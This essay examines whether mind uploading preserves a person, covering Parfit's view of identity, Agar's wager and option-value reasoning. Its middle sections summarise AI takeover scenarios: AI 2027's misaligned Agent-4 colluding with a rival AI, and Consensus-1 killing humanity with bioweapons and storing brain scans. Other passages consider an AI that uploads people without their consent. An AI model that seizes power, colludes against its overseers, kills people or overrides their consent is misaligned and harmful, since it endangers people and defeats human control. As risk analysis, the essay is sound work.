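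Parfit rejects the assumption, which most of this debate shares, that a person must either survive or not. He thinks a person's existence consists in a body and a series of connected thoughts and experiences, with no separate soul that must be either present or absent. He imagines a range of operations that replace anywhere from none to all of his cells with exact duplicates. If no cells are replaced, the person who wakes up is Parfit. If all of them are replaced, many people would say that person is someone else. If there were a sharp boundary somewhere in between, replacing a few more cells would determine whether Parfit lived or died.

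Parfit concludes that in some of these cases the question "will that person be me?" has no answer. Someone who knew exactly which cells the surgeon would replace, and how the resulting person would think and feel, would know everything that was going to happen. Whether to call that person "me" would then be a choice about description, like whether to call a stereo with several new components the same stereo.

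Parfit then argues that a fact of this kind can't be what gives people a reason to care about their future. Suppose that he is partly paralysed and his identical twin is dying of a brain disease. A surgeon could attach Parfit's head to his twin's healthy body. Philosophers who think a person is a particular body would say that Parfit dies and his brother wakes up with false memories. Parfit would accept the operation without deciding whether they are right, because the person who woke up would have his brain and go on with his life, free of the paralysis. He thinks most of what matters is that someone in the future has the right psychological links to him, such as memories, intentions and character.

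An upload of Anna could have all of these, so a follower of Parfit may think running her scan would recover most of what she lost. The surgery example doesn't quite show this, because Parfit's own brain survives and produces the links in the normal way, whereas the AI would have destroyed Anna's brain.

The philosopher Mark Johnston thinks that Parfit has the order of importance backwards. A heartbeat may not matter for its own sake, but it can matter because it is part of someone's being alive. In the same way, the physical facts may matter because they make up Anna's survival. Parfit answers that this gives a word more importance than the reality it describes. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that people who revise their view of identity so that uploading counts as survival still have to explain why anyone should want to survive in that sense.

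Even if Parfit is right, an upload still has to be conscious to undo the loss. He contrasts personal identity with an unfamiliar creature that wriggles after an injury. The creature may be in great pain or it may feel nothing, and he finds it incredible that these could be two descriptions of the same state of affairs.

### Agar's wager

Anna might have to decide whether to upload before anyone had resolved these disputes. Agar treats the decision as a bet. He calls it Searle's wager, after Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God even if he probably doesn't exist. Agar imagines a future where medicine can already extend life and improve the brain without replacing it. People who upload then would gain enormous mental powers if computers can be conscious, but would die if computers can't.

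The table gives these outcomes illustrative values. Death counts as 0, and a successful upload as 100.

| | The upload is conscious and is Anna | The upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Anna refuses | 90: a long, healthy, enhanced biological life | 90: the same life |
| Anna uploads and her brain is destroyed | 100: a longer life and far greater abilities | 0: Anna is dead |

Let *p* be the probability that uploading kills Anna. Refusing has an expected value of 90 and uploading has an expected value of 100 × (1 − *p*), so the two are equal when *p* is 0.10. Agar suggests that someone might be 80 per cent confident that computers can think, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of death. Uploading is then worth 80, which is less than 90, so Anna should refuse even though she thinks uploading would probably work.

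The result depends heavily on how much Anna stands to gain. If a successful upload were worth 1,000, she should accept unless the chance of death were above 91 per cent. Agar therefore has to show that the gain is modest. He points out that most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million, although the average payout is the same, because a million already buys most of what they want. Similarly, people who are healthy, long-lived and good at languages have few desires that only a vastly larger mind could satisfy. He adds that such a mind might no longer care about the people Anna loves.

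Neil Levy's *Searle's Wager* (2011) makes several objections to the bet. One responds to Agar's claim, in an earlier book, that the wager requires only a nonzero probability that Searle is right. Levy replies that a rule against any action that might be fatal would forbid almost everything. According to a summary on the website of IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, his examples include crossing the road and the partial brain implants that Agar himself recommends. The values in the table support this objection. If uploading had a one-in-a-million chance of killing Anna, its expected value would be 99.9999 and she should accept.

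Levy also thinks that Agar changes perspective halfway through his argument. IEET explains that Agar judges uploaders' losses as people with long, enhanced lives would, but judges their gains as people today would. A million pounds means less to someone who is already a millionaire. Likewise, people who had been healthy for centuries might care much more than people today about what only an upload could have.

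*Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) describes Agar's answer. He concedes that a non-zero chance of death isn't enough to make uploading unreasonable, but argues that the chance is still too high for a reasonable person to accept. He thinks that when people disagree with us despite having the same evidence and no ulterior motive, we should take seriously the possibility that they are right. He imagines an all-knowing being who offers people a bet in which they win a small cash prize if their basic philosophical beliefs are true and die if they are false. Agar is fairly sure of his own beliefs but wouldn't take the bet. The article objects that this only repeats the wager in a more general form.

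Agar's principle gives Anna a reason to be less certain, but it doesn't specify how much less. On the values in the table, she should refuse if the risk is 20 per cent and accept if it is 2 per cent, and she could take Searle seriously and hold either figure. The table also leaves out the chance that the upload is conscious but is someone else. If Anna thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the upload will be conscious, and a 70 per cent chance that a conscious upload would be her, her chance of surviving is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent. This makes the case for refusing much stronger, although multiplying enough doubts together can make almost any plan look hopeless. A follower of Parfit wouldn't count the doubt about identity in this way.

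The bet changes for someone who is dying. If Anna has terminal cancer, refusing might be worth 1 instead of 90, and she should upload unless she is more than 99 per cent sure that it would kill her. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational in that situation. An AI might argue that everyone is slowly dying, so all of humanity is in Anna's position. But a superintelligence able to scan every brain might also be able to treat cancer and ageing, or at least preserve dying people's brains intact until it knew more. Either would raise the value of refusing.

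### If everyone makes the same bet

If 8 billion people had an operation with a 20 per cent risk of death, about 1.6 billion would die. If 8 billion people were uploaded and there was a 20 per cent chance that computers of this kind can't be conscious, the expected number of deaths would also be 1.6 billion. But the computers' capacity for consciousness would be the same for everyone, so there would be a 20 per cent chance that everybody died and an 80 per cent chance that nobody died for this reason.

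Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* considers the worst case, in which unconscious uploads replace humanity and the experiences that make life worth living could disappear for good. The loss would leave no obvious sign, and the population register would show no deaths. Anna's upload would go to work and laugh at her sister's jokes. If someone asked whether it was conscious, it would perform a computer's version of introspection and report that it was. Agar notes that this wouldn't be a lie, since the upload would not be aware of deceiving anyone. The sister's upload would believe the report, in whatever sense an unconscious system believes things.

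If a plague killed 99 per cent of humanity, the survivors would see the bodies, look for the cause and try to protect one another. But if uploads were unconscious, their apparent success would encourage more deaths, because anyone still deciding whether to upload would meet millions of seemingly happy uploads who recommended it. Nautilus makes the same point about adding chips to one's own brain, which might end a person's life without their knowing it.

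Someone who discovered this mistake might be able to repair it. Parfit's imaginary machine builds a new body from organic materials, and a perfect scan would hold enough information to build a biological brain. The resulting person would be conscious. If psychological links are what matters, Anna would have recovered most of what she lost, though Olson would say that she was still dead. But nobody would begin the repair without a reason to suspect a mistake, and debate among the uploads might not provide one. Uploads of philosophers who had agreed with Searle might go on arguing that computers can't be conscious, and uploads of their opponents would give the same replies as before.

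If functionalists are right, this disaster is impossible, because anything organised like Anna's brain would be conscious. The danger is therefore only as large as the chance that they are wrong. An AI that only stored everyone's scans would see an empty planet, which might lead it to reconsider. If it ran the scans, billions of copies would tell it that the plan had worked, even if none of them were conscious.

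### What trials could reveal

A cautious AI might first test uploading on a few volunteers. If it used a nondestructive method, the volunteers would still be alive if something went wrong, and it could compare each upload with the living person. An upload that had forgotten a cousin's name, lost a skill or become unusually short-tempered would reveal a fault in the scan or the emulation. Finding such faults would be valuable because an inaccurate scan can destroy a person on any theory of identity.

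The comparison wouldn't show whether the upload was conscious, because the volunteer can't feel what the upload feels. It also wouldn't settle whether people survive destructive uploading. The volunteer would say "I'm still here", but someone who believes that people survive as their closest continuation would expect the volunteer to say so while the original body was alive. Parfit argues more generally that nobody would learn anything new about identity from carrying out the procedure, because any replica of him would think that it was him.

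Gradual replacement seems more promising because the same patient can describe what is happening. Agar imagines surgeons removing the parts of a brain that do arithmetic, storing them safely and installing a chip. They ask the patient whether multiplying five by five feels different. If the patient hesitates or reports something odd, the chip isn't doing what the tissue did. But if the chip sends the rest of the brain exactly the same signals as the tissue did, the patient will give the same answer whether or not any conscious thought accompanied the calculation.

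Restoring the original tissue wouldn't help either. If the surgeons replaced the parts responsible for colour vision with the chip for a week, it would pass the same information to the patient's memory. The patient would later recall a week of ordinary colours, even if they had experienced no colour at the time.

The usual rule for updating a probability shows why more volunteers wouldn't help. Suppose the AI starts out 80 per cent confident that uploads are conscious. A perfect upload would say with probability 1 that it was conscious, whether or not it was. After hearing it say so, the AI's confidence should be (0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1), which is still 80 per cent. A million identical reports would leave the figure unchanged. The AI could improve its estimate only with evidence that bears on the theories, such as a discovery about which processes in a living brain produce experience.

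People would probably become more confident in uploading anyway. Chalmers expects that once they have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that uploads are conscious, and the idea that gradual uploading kills people will seem faintly ridiculous. He thinks they would most likely be right. But he predicts the same change of opinion whether or not they are right, so an AI that waited for public agreement would still not know whether the procedure was safe.

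## How an AI might come to scan and destroy people

The AI in the thought experiment wants people to survive but is wrong about what survival requires. Most writing on AI and human extinction concerns systems with worse motives, though some of those systems might scan brains too. An AI indifferent to people might kill them and keep the scans as records or to sell. One that cared about them slightly might keep them in whatever form used the fewest resources. A well-meaning AI might upload them without asking. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the probabilities people give these outcomes are personal guesses.

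### An indifferent AI that keeps records

*AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario about the development of superintelligence, describes a mass scanning of people. An American company builds a system called Agent-4, which wants to do research and gain knowledge and influence. It cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects. In the "race" ending, one of two, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 despite signs that it is misaligned. Agent-4 designs a successor to serve Agent-4's interests, and the successor strikes a deal with a rival Chinese AI. The two AIs then design a replacement for themselves, Consensus-1, which inherits the aims of both.

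In 2030 Consensus-1 spends about three months building factories and solar panels around populated areas, then decides that people are too much of an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have silently infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". By 2035 datacentres and laboratories cover the Earth, and a memory bank holds the scans along with the genomes of humans, animals and plants.

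A footnote in the PDF edition of *AI 2027* reads: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." Even if a good enough scan can preserve a person, the robots would have to reach billions of bodies before the brain tissue broke down.

Consensus-1 kills people because it wants their land, not because it wants to scan them. The scans take little extra effort and suit Agent-4's interest in knowledge. Consensus-1 also breeds human-like creatures, "to humans what corgis are to wolves", that sit in offices all day approving of everything the AIs do. So Agent-4 does want something like people around, but existing people are not the best way to get it.

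Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario one of many possible futures, and compare guessing such a system's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The scenario gives a concrete sequence of events that could lead to mass scanning, but it is not evidence that the sequence is likely.

Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more general argument that an indifferent AI would kill everyone. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he says that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect". His essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) gives several reasons:

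- Plants and animals contain energy that the AI could use. It could mine asteroids as well, so the existence of other resources would not protect anyone.
- If the AI surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze.
- People who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a rival.
- The AI would have no lasting reason to trade with people, because it could eventually rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

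Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car was invented. The remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around.

### Selling scans to aliens

In the discussion below his essay, Soares grants that an AI might save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. He first calls this plausible, then lists it among ideas he finds "relatively implausible", and says he hasn't thought much about the details. He still regards it as a form of death, because the AI would destroy everyone's bodies before any sale.

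The trade would require buyers who value humans. Some aliens might want to rescue them out of kindness, and others might want to study them or put them in a zoo. An AI that didn't know who was out there would have a reason to store scans until it found out. A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's essay *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that scans would appeal to the widest range of buyers. The AI could offer an untouched copy to a collector, or run the scans and rebuild the solar system for a buyer who wanted people to have their old home back. It would lose only buyers who required the original solar system to have continued without interruption.

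The AI might have to wait a very long time to be paid. In *AI 2027*, the AIs have theoretical reasons to expect no aliens within about fifty million light years. Even if two civilisations that far apart expanded towards each other at nearly the speed of light, they would need about 25 million years to meet. The AI would have to protect the scans all that time on the chance that somebody would want them. A buyer who was only curious might also be satisfied with scans of a few thousand people, in which case the AI would have little reason to keep 8 billion.

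### Whether sparing people would cost too much

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that an AI takeover has perhaps a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. He thinks Soares's argument doesn't explain why the chance is that high, because sparing people would take so little of a superintelligence's resources.

Keeping the planet liveable for people would mainly delay the AI, because developing industry on Earth as fast as possible would wreck the environment they need. As the universe expands, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach, so an AI that starts spreading through space later will reach fewer of them. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, which would lose the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could ever obtain.

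Human societies routinely spend far more than a trillionth of their resources, which is about $100 a year, on things they care about only slightly, such as protecting the environment or honouring gods that other people believe in. Even a tiny preference about whether humans lived could matter more to an AI than the resources it would gain by killing them.

Christiano thinks there are many ways an AI could come to have a preference for sparing people, since people created it and it has dealt with them. It might also spare them as part of a bargain. Under one proposal, a civilisation that kept control of its own AI could simulate other AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their creators, and reward those that treat their creators kindly. An AI that had really won might then spare people in case it was in such a simulation. This is an example of acausal trade, in which each side acts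 on a prediction of the other without contact. Soares says that a related argument for cooperation between distant civilisations has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

Soares answers that his essay is about an AI that is completely indifferent, and that making an AI care even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano could accept that an indifferent AI would kill everyone, because his dispute is over how likely complete indifference is. He considers it less likely to kill humanity than three other causes:

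- AIs might fight one another, and a few days' advantage could decide the war.
- An AI that was still fairly weak might have to kill people to win or keep power.
- An AI might want something incompatible with human survival, such as turning the Earth in particular into a giant datacentre.

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for their book, Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote that it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They added that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty, and compared it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save the friend but leave them paralysed.

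### How Greenblatt reaches 50 per cent

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considers what would happen if misaligned AIs had taken effectively all power, without having acquired it through deals that they largely honour. He guesses that about 50 per cent of living people would die in expectation and that there would be a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. The figures do not account for how likely such a takeover is. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

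| Cause of death | Guess about deaths | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 25% of people die in expectation, if industry does not cause extinction | 5%, on the same condition |

The estimate for industrial expansion depends on whether AIs would make a small sacrifice for people. Greenblatt guesses that there is an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because somebody would pay them. He puts the chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough at 20 per cent. The AIs might be too impatient to accept any delay, or be competing too fiercely to slow down. They might also simply neglect to do it, as people and organisations often do with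 very minor goals, even ones that require very little. This leaves a 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 per cent, chance that a small motive exists and is enough, which he rounds to 70 per cent.

He also gives a 30 per cent chance to a much stronger motive, which would overcome most of these obstacles. That reduces the 20 per cent to about 15 per cent and raises the chance of success to 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 per cent. Some AIs might not want rapid industrial growth at all, which improves people's prospects slightly more. He estimates a 25 per cent chance that industry kills a high fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

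The figures in the last column add up to 24 per cent, close to his overall estimate of 25 per cent for extinction. He guesses that 35 per cent of people would die in the other 75 per cent of cases, so the expected share of people killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 per cent.

Greenblatt has changed his estimates considerably. In the earlier discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance that everyone would die if it did. He later reduced the first figure to 20 per cent. After publishing his notes he became more pessimistic again, and put the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something as bad to them, at perhaps 35 per cent. He had no data on AI takeovers, so these revisions came from further thought and discussion. One reader of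 the notes doubted that anyone knows enough to estimate these chances.

Greenblatt and Christiano say that the exact figure shouldn't much affect how seriously people take the risk. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 per cent. Another participant in the discussion with Soares objected that the difference matters for honest communication, because most people care more about whether AI will kill them and their families than about who controls distant galaxies.

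### Whether slight caring is enough

A billionth of an AI's resources could still be an enormous amount. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes supposes that an AI would have to give up one galaxy out of a billion to spare the Earth. If the AI simply adds up the value of everything it owns, it will spare the Earth only if it values the Earth more than that galaxy, no matter how many other galaxies it has.

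The commenter compares this to shopping for fruit. Unless they want variety, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1 per cent of the pantry with apples. An AI could likewise prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, yet never choose people when it could have something else instead.

Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a billionth of its resources for people however rich it became. He thinks humans often care in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. His critic answers that people behave like this because they are bad at responding to very large numbers, and that a superintelligence with the same weakness would be much less capable. Greenblatt thinks an advanced AI might still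 care how it treats existing people, as well as about the total value of what it ends up with.

Estimates of how much an AI would have to give up for people can't settle this disagreement. A billionth of its resources is a small amount to an AI that sets aside a share of its wealth for people, but a large one to an AI that compares every galaxy with its best alternative use. An AI might also have billions of other minor concerns, each with as strong a claim on its resources as humanity has.

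The same commenter adds a toy model of an AI that chooses partly at random but favours the options it values more. If it made one quick choice about the Earth, a slight preference for people would sometimes be enough to save them. But if sparing people required a long plan, the AI would have many chances to change its mind. With a 10 per cent chance of sticking to the plan at each of ten steps, it would finish once in ten billion attempts. The model gives less reason to worry about an AI that can commit to a decision and carry it through.

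The AI might also care about the wrong thing. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer, "Not in the way that matters." They argue that an AI that behaves nicely 95 per cent of the time isn't necessarily 95 per cent nice, because it might behave well today for many different reasons. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he would still count people as killed if it replaced them with an improved imitation. An AI with a slight interest in human minds, or in information about humans, might get everything it wanted from a set of scans.

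### Keeping people in the cheapest form

Even if an AI cared about existing people, it might not keep them in the form they would choose. Greenblatt compares how much of an AI's resources three ways of sparing them would use. Preserving the Earth's environment would take the most, and letting the oceans boil while people lived in shelters would take less. Each would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

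Suppose an AI was willing to use a hundred-billionth of its resources on humanity. If shelters required a billionth of its resources and uploads a trillionth, uploads would fit easily within that limit, but shelters would not. The AI would scan everyone by whatever method used the fewest resources, and if that method destroyed their brains, it would consider this the kindest option within the limit.

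Greenblatt later replied to a commenter that the AI would have to round people up either way, to scan them or to put them in shelters, and that the two delays seem comparable. Once the AI had spread through space, it would give up far less by leaving people a whole star than it had lost through the original delay. It would then save little by uploading people who wanted to keep their bodies, and if it cared about their preferences, it would probably let them stay in their bodies. The commenter still doubted that a slightly kind AI would keep people exactly as they are, because this is only one of many things it might do.

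Saving resources would be a stronger motive for scanning people if the AI only stored the scans. A stored scan needs no food, shelter or simulated world, and the AI could put off running it indefinitely.

### A well-meaning AI that doesn't ask

Little has been written about well-meaning AIs that upload people by mistake. Writers on AI takeover mostly ask whether an AI would care about people, and say much less about an AI that cares about them but is wrong about what keeps them alive.

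The closest account of this is in the comments on Greenblatt's notes, where one commenter suspects that many people would choose uploading if they understood their situation, and thinks an AI could reasonably conclude, "I do think I just know better than you what you will want". This AI predicts what people would decide after perhaps a month's thought and acts on the prediction without giving them that time. It isn't trying to save money or get people out of the way.

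Some people imagine that humans with power over aliens would similarly override the aliens' wishes, believing they were doing good. Greenblatt asks whether humans would do anything as bad as killing to aliens who wanted to stay on their own planet. One commenter replies that humans might respect the aliens' other wishes but upload them anyway, because computers made from the planet's matter could hold vastly more minds. Another imagines a civilisation whose conventional morality requires it to build a machine that will turn everyone, including the children, into paperclips. This commenter predicts that many humans would demand violent intervention, however strongly the civilisation objected.

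The AI in the thought experiment wants people to live and believes that a scan preserves them. Two other beliefs could lead it to act without permission. It might predict that people would agree after enough thought, and so treat their refusal as a misunderstanding, like a child's refusal of a vaccine. It might also expect some people to die while it waited for permission, and so scan everyone immediately.

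If the AI is right that people survive being scanned but wrong about what they would agree to, those people live on in a form they never wanted. An AI that refused to act without consent would spare everyone who said no, even if it was wrong about survival.

There is good reason to doubt that a caring AI would go this far. If Greenblatt's estimates are roughly right, a superintelligence would give up almost nothing by protecting people's bodies while it waited for them to decide. It could scan volunteers and leave everyone else alone. To scan everyone at once, it would have to be very confident in a disputed theory of survival and give people's objections very little weight. If good intentions usually come with respect for people's choices, such an AI seems less likely than an indifferent one, but nobody has shown that the two would go together in an AI.

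The false belief also matters more in an AI that means well, because such an AI would have every reason to leave people alive if it learned that scanning would kill them. An indifferent AI would kill people whatever it believed about scans, so correcting the belief would save nobody.

### Consent as the test of death

An estimate of deaths needs a rule for counting uploads, and Greenblatt bases his on consent. He counts someone uploaded without permission as dead if they would reject what happened on reflection, for example because they strongly disliked their life as an upload. He doesn't count it as a death if the person agreed to be uploaded or would accept it on reflection. He applies a similar rule to other changes, so if an AI rewired everyone's brain to make them approve of it, he would count them as dead even though their bodies were alive.

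Consent can be hard to judge when the AI controls the choices. One commenter imagines an AI that lets people choose between dying, living in a basic shelter, and becoming uploads with a standard of living perhaps a thousand times higher. Most people might choose uploading, but the commenter calls this ambiguous consent at best, and thinks that many people with today's beliefs would see the result as closer to death than to survival. Another commenter notes that many religious people hope their souls will live on after death. They might prefer an ordinary death to existing as an upload that an AI sells to aliens for their zoo.

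Greenblatt agrees that uploads are a messy case when people would accept them only afterwards, but says that counting all of these as deaths wouldn't change his numbers much. He expects that an AI that cares enough to keep people alive would also respect their wish to keep their bodies, since this would take few extra resources.

The rule lets him estimate how many people would suffer something they regard as a disaster without first deciding which theory of identity is right. It doesn't determine who survives. If uploads are not conscious, people who signed a consent form die, as do those the AI scanned by force. If people do survive uploading, that includes those who hated the idea, though they have still suffered a serious wrong.

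It also matters who does the reflecting. If the AI predicts what a living person would conclude, it may build its own philosophical mistake into the prediction. If it asks the upload afterwards, the upload may approve of the procedure whether or not it is conscious. The AI could also influence a living person's decision by choosing which arguments to present. Asking people beforehand and accepting a refusal would protect those who say no, including those who do so only because they don't trust the AI's theory.

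### Who controls the stored scans

Even if the stored scans were good enough to bring people back, the loss would be recoverable only if someone was able and willing to revive them and treat them well. After an AI takeover, the AI would decide whether anyone like that ever got the scans.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argues that if an AI keeps uploads paused until it meets aliens who care about humans, the uploaded people are effectively dead, because it will probably never meet any. Greenblatt agrees that an upload that is never restarted counts as a death, but he expects that an AI with any motive to run the uploads would do so, since this would take extremely few resources. That gives reason for hope if the AI cares about people, but much less if it kept the scans only for research or sale.

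The scans in *AI 2027* belong to an AI that killed everyone because they were in the way. It might study the scans forever, delete them to make room for something else, or revive people for its own purposes. If it sold the scans, the buyer might be kind, but might also want to keep people as exhibits. Greenblatt mentions that an AI could threaten to harm humans to influence others who care about them, and thinks this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. A digital scan is easy to copy, so one cruel owner could harm a person many times over, even if another owner had revived the same person and treated them well.

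Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 per cent chance that a scan holds enough information, a 20 per cent chance that anyone ever runs it, and a 50 per cent chance that whoever does treats the person well. The chance of a good revival is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5 per cent, before allowing for doubt about whether the upload is the same person. As in Agar's wager, these odds might be worth taking for a dying person if the chance of a terrible revival is small enough, but not for a healthy person whom the AI could have left alone.

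## The value of waiting when an act cannot be undone

If an AI leaves people alone today, it can still scan them next year, but it can't restore brains it has destroyed. In the 1970s, economists showed that keeping such a choice open has value and worked out how to calculate it.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in future. A government that preserves the land can still develop it later if people turn out not to care about it, but a government that develops it can't restore the wilderness if they turn out to care a great deal. New information is therefore more useful to a government that has waited. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

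The result holds even for a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about expected value and so is indifferent between a certain 5 and an even chance of 10 or nothing. Such an agent should still demand more of an irreversible act than of a reversible one, because by acting irreversibly it gives up the chance to use whatever it learns later. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, explains that cost-benefit analysis has to allow for this when uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more are all present.

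### A worked example

Suppose an AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that copies preserve people. If they do, destructive scanning is worth +10. If they don't, it is worth −50. Leaving everyone alone is worth 0. The AI can scan now or wait a year, but waiting reduces the possible gain from 10 to 8, because some people will die before they are scanned.

| Choice | Copies preserve people (0.9) | Copies don't (0.1) | Expected value |
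|---|---|---|---|
| Scan now | +10 | −50 | 4 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | +8 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then scan | +8 | −50 | 2.2 |
| Never scan | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scanning immediately has a positive expected value, so an AI that compared it only with never scanning would go ahead. But waiting and learning the truth is worth more, at 7.2.

Quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without learning. In this example it is 7.2 − 2.2, or 5. An AI that waited and learned nothing would still scan, since 2.2 is more than 0. An AI that learned whether copies preserved people would scan only if they did, so it would avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing 50, which accounts for the difference of 5.

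Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the full rule for deciding when to act, which uses three quantities:

- The net present value is the value of acting now compared with never acting, which is 4.
- The quasi-option value is 5.
- The simple option value is the value of being able to act later even without new information, compared with never acting. Here it is 2.2.

The AI should act now only if the first quantity exceeds the sum of the other two. Since 4 is less than 5 + 2.2, it should wait.

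Comparing what the AI loses and gains by waiting gives the same answer. It gives up 2 units of gain with a probability of 0.9, an expected loss of 1.8. It also avoids an expected loss of 5, so waiting leaves it 3.2 better off in expectation than scanning now. Traeger points out that writers on investment, following Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, use the term "option value" for this net benefit of 3.2. Environmental economists usually use it for the 5, which leaves out what the AI loses by delaying.

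Suppose instead that the AI could undo a mistaken scan and restore everyone to the life they had before, with a loss of only 2. Scanning now would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2, or 8.8, which is more than the 7.2 from waiting, so the AI should go ahead. The chance of a mistake is still 10 per cent, but the AI can learn from the result of the scan and repair any damage.

A positive quasi-option value doesn't always mean that an agent should wait. If a year's delay reduced the gain from 10 to 4, waiting and learning would be worth 0.9 × 4, or 3.6. An AI that waited but learned nothing would not scan, because scanning would have an expected value of −1.4, so the quasi-option value would be the whole 3.6. Scanning now would still be better, because it would be worth 4. Waiting is worse than scanning now whenever delay cuts the gain below 4 ÷ 0.9, or about 4.4.

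### How sure the agent is

The answer also depends on the AI's confidence. Let *p* be the probability that copies preserve people. Scanning now is worth 10*p* − 50(1 − *p*), and waiting to learn the truth is worth 8*p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 96 per cent, so an AI more confident than that should scan at once. If a mistake were worth −500 instead of −50, the AI would have to be more than 99.6 per cent sure to justify scanning now.

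The AI in the thought experiment is certain, so it would calculate a quasi-option value of zero, and Arrow and Fisher's result gives it no reason to wait.

A slightly less extreme AI could also go wrong. Suppose it is 99 per cent confident that copies preserve people, but its judgements on questions this difficult are right only 90 per cent of the time. It calculates that scanning now is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 7.92, so it scans. Had it used 90 per cent, scanning would have been worth 4 and waiting 7.2, so it would have waited. The AI can't find the mistake by checking its arithmetic, because the error is in the probability it supplied. Overconfidence gives an agent more reason to wait, but also leads it to undervalue waiting.

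### When no learning comes

If the AI would learn nothing by waiting, it should compare 4 with 2.2 and scan now. As *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* explains, delay can be better than acting at once only if people expect to be better informed later or expect the act itself to become more beneficial.

This is a serious difficulty for the scanning case, since trials on volunteers wouldn't settle whether people survive. But waiting can still be the better choice even if the AI isn't sure of finding an answer. Suppose a year of research has some chance of revealing the truth and otherwise reveals nothing. Waiting is then worth 2.2 plus 5 times that chance, which is better than scanning now if the chance is above 36 per cent.

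Partial answers help too. Suppose half of the AI's 10 per cent doubt is about biology, such as whether memory depends on molecules that the scan misses, and half is about philosophy. If research could settle only the biological half, the AI would still face a 5 per cent chance of losing 50 when it went ahead. Waiting would be worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.05 × 50, or 4.7, which is more than 4. The AI could therefore have a good reason to wait even if it thought the philosophical question had no answer. Once the research was finished, though, the same reasoning would favour scanning, despite a 5 per cent chance that everyone would die.

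### When waiting is also irreversible

Waiting usually keeps both choices open, but it doesn't if delay also destroys something permanently.

As in Agar's wager, someone who is dying has a better case for accepting the scan now. Waiting is worth 0 to her, because she won't live to use what researchers discover. Humanity as a whole is in a mixture of the two situations, since most people will still be alive next year but some won't. The fall from 10 to 8 is meant to represent those who die. Anyone who thinks the value should fall to 4 instead will reach the opposite conclusion from the same formula.

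Precautions can also use up resources that nobody can recover. The OECD gives the example of equipment that has only one use. A government that builds such equipment to prevent a possible harm can't get the money back if the harm turns out to be imaginary. When both the precaution and the project are irreversible, the chance to learn more could be a reason to delay either one.

### Epstein's conditions

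In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980), the economist Larry Epstein asks whether the prospect of better information always makes people keep more options open. He studies an agent that makes one decision, receives some information and then makes another. He counts one source of information as better than another if nobody would be worse off using it, whatever decision they faced.

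For an all-or-nothing irreversible act, the answer is yes, and the proof is short:

1. Better information can't reduce the value of waiting, by definition.
2. It can't change the expected value of acting now, because an agent that has acted has no decision left to make.
3. So if waiting was already the better choice, better information will never make acting now the better choice instead.

Many decisions are about how much to do. Epstein considers a planner who chooses how much farmland to pave over for highways this year, knowing that nobody can turn a highway back into a farm. Here too, as expected, the more the planner will learn before next year's decision, the less they should pave now.

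The result can fail for savings. A person divides their wealth between spending now and saving for two later periods, and will learn something about future investment returns before deciding how much to save the second time. Spending is the irreversible act, because they can't get the money back. Better information gives them a reason to save more now, because they will be able to invest the money more wisely. But it also means they can expect to be better off later, which gives them a reason to spend more today.

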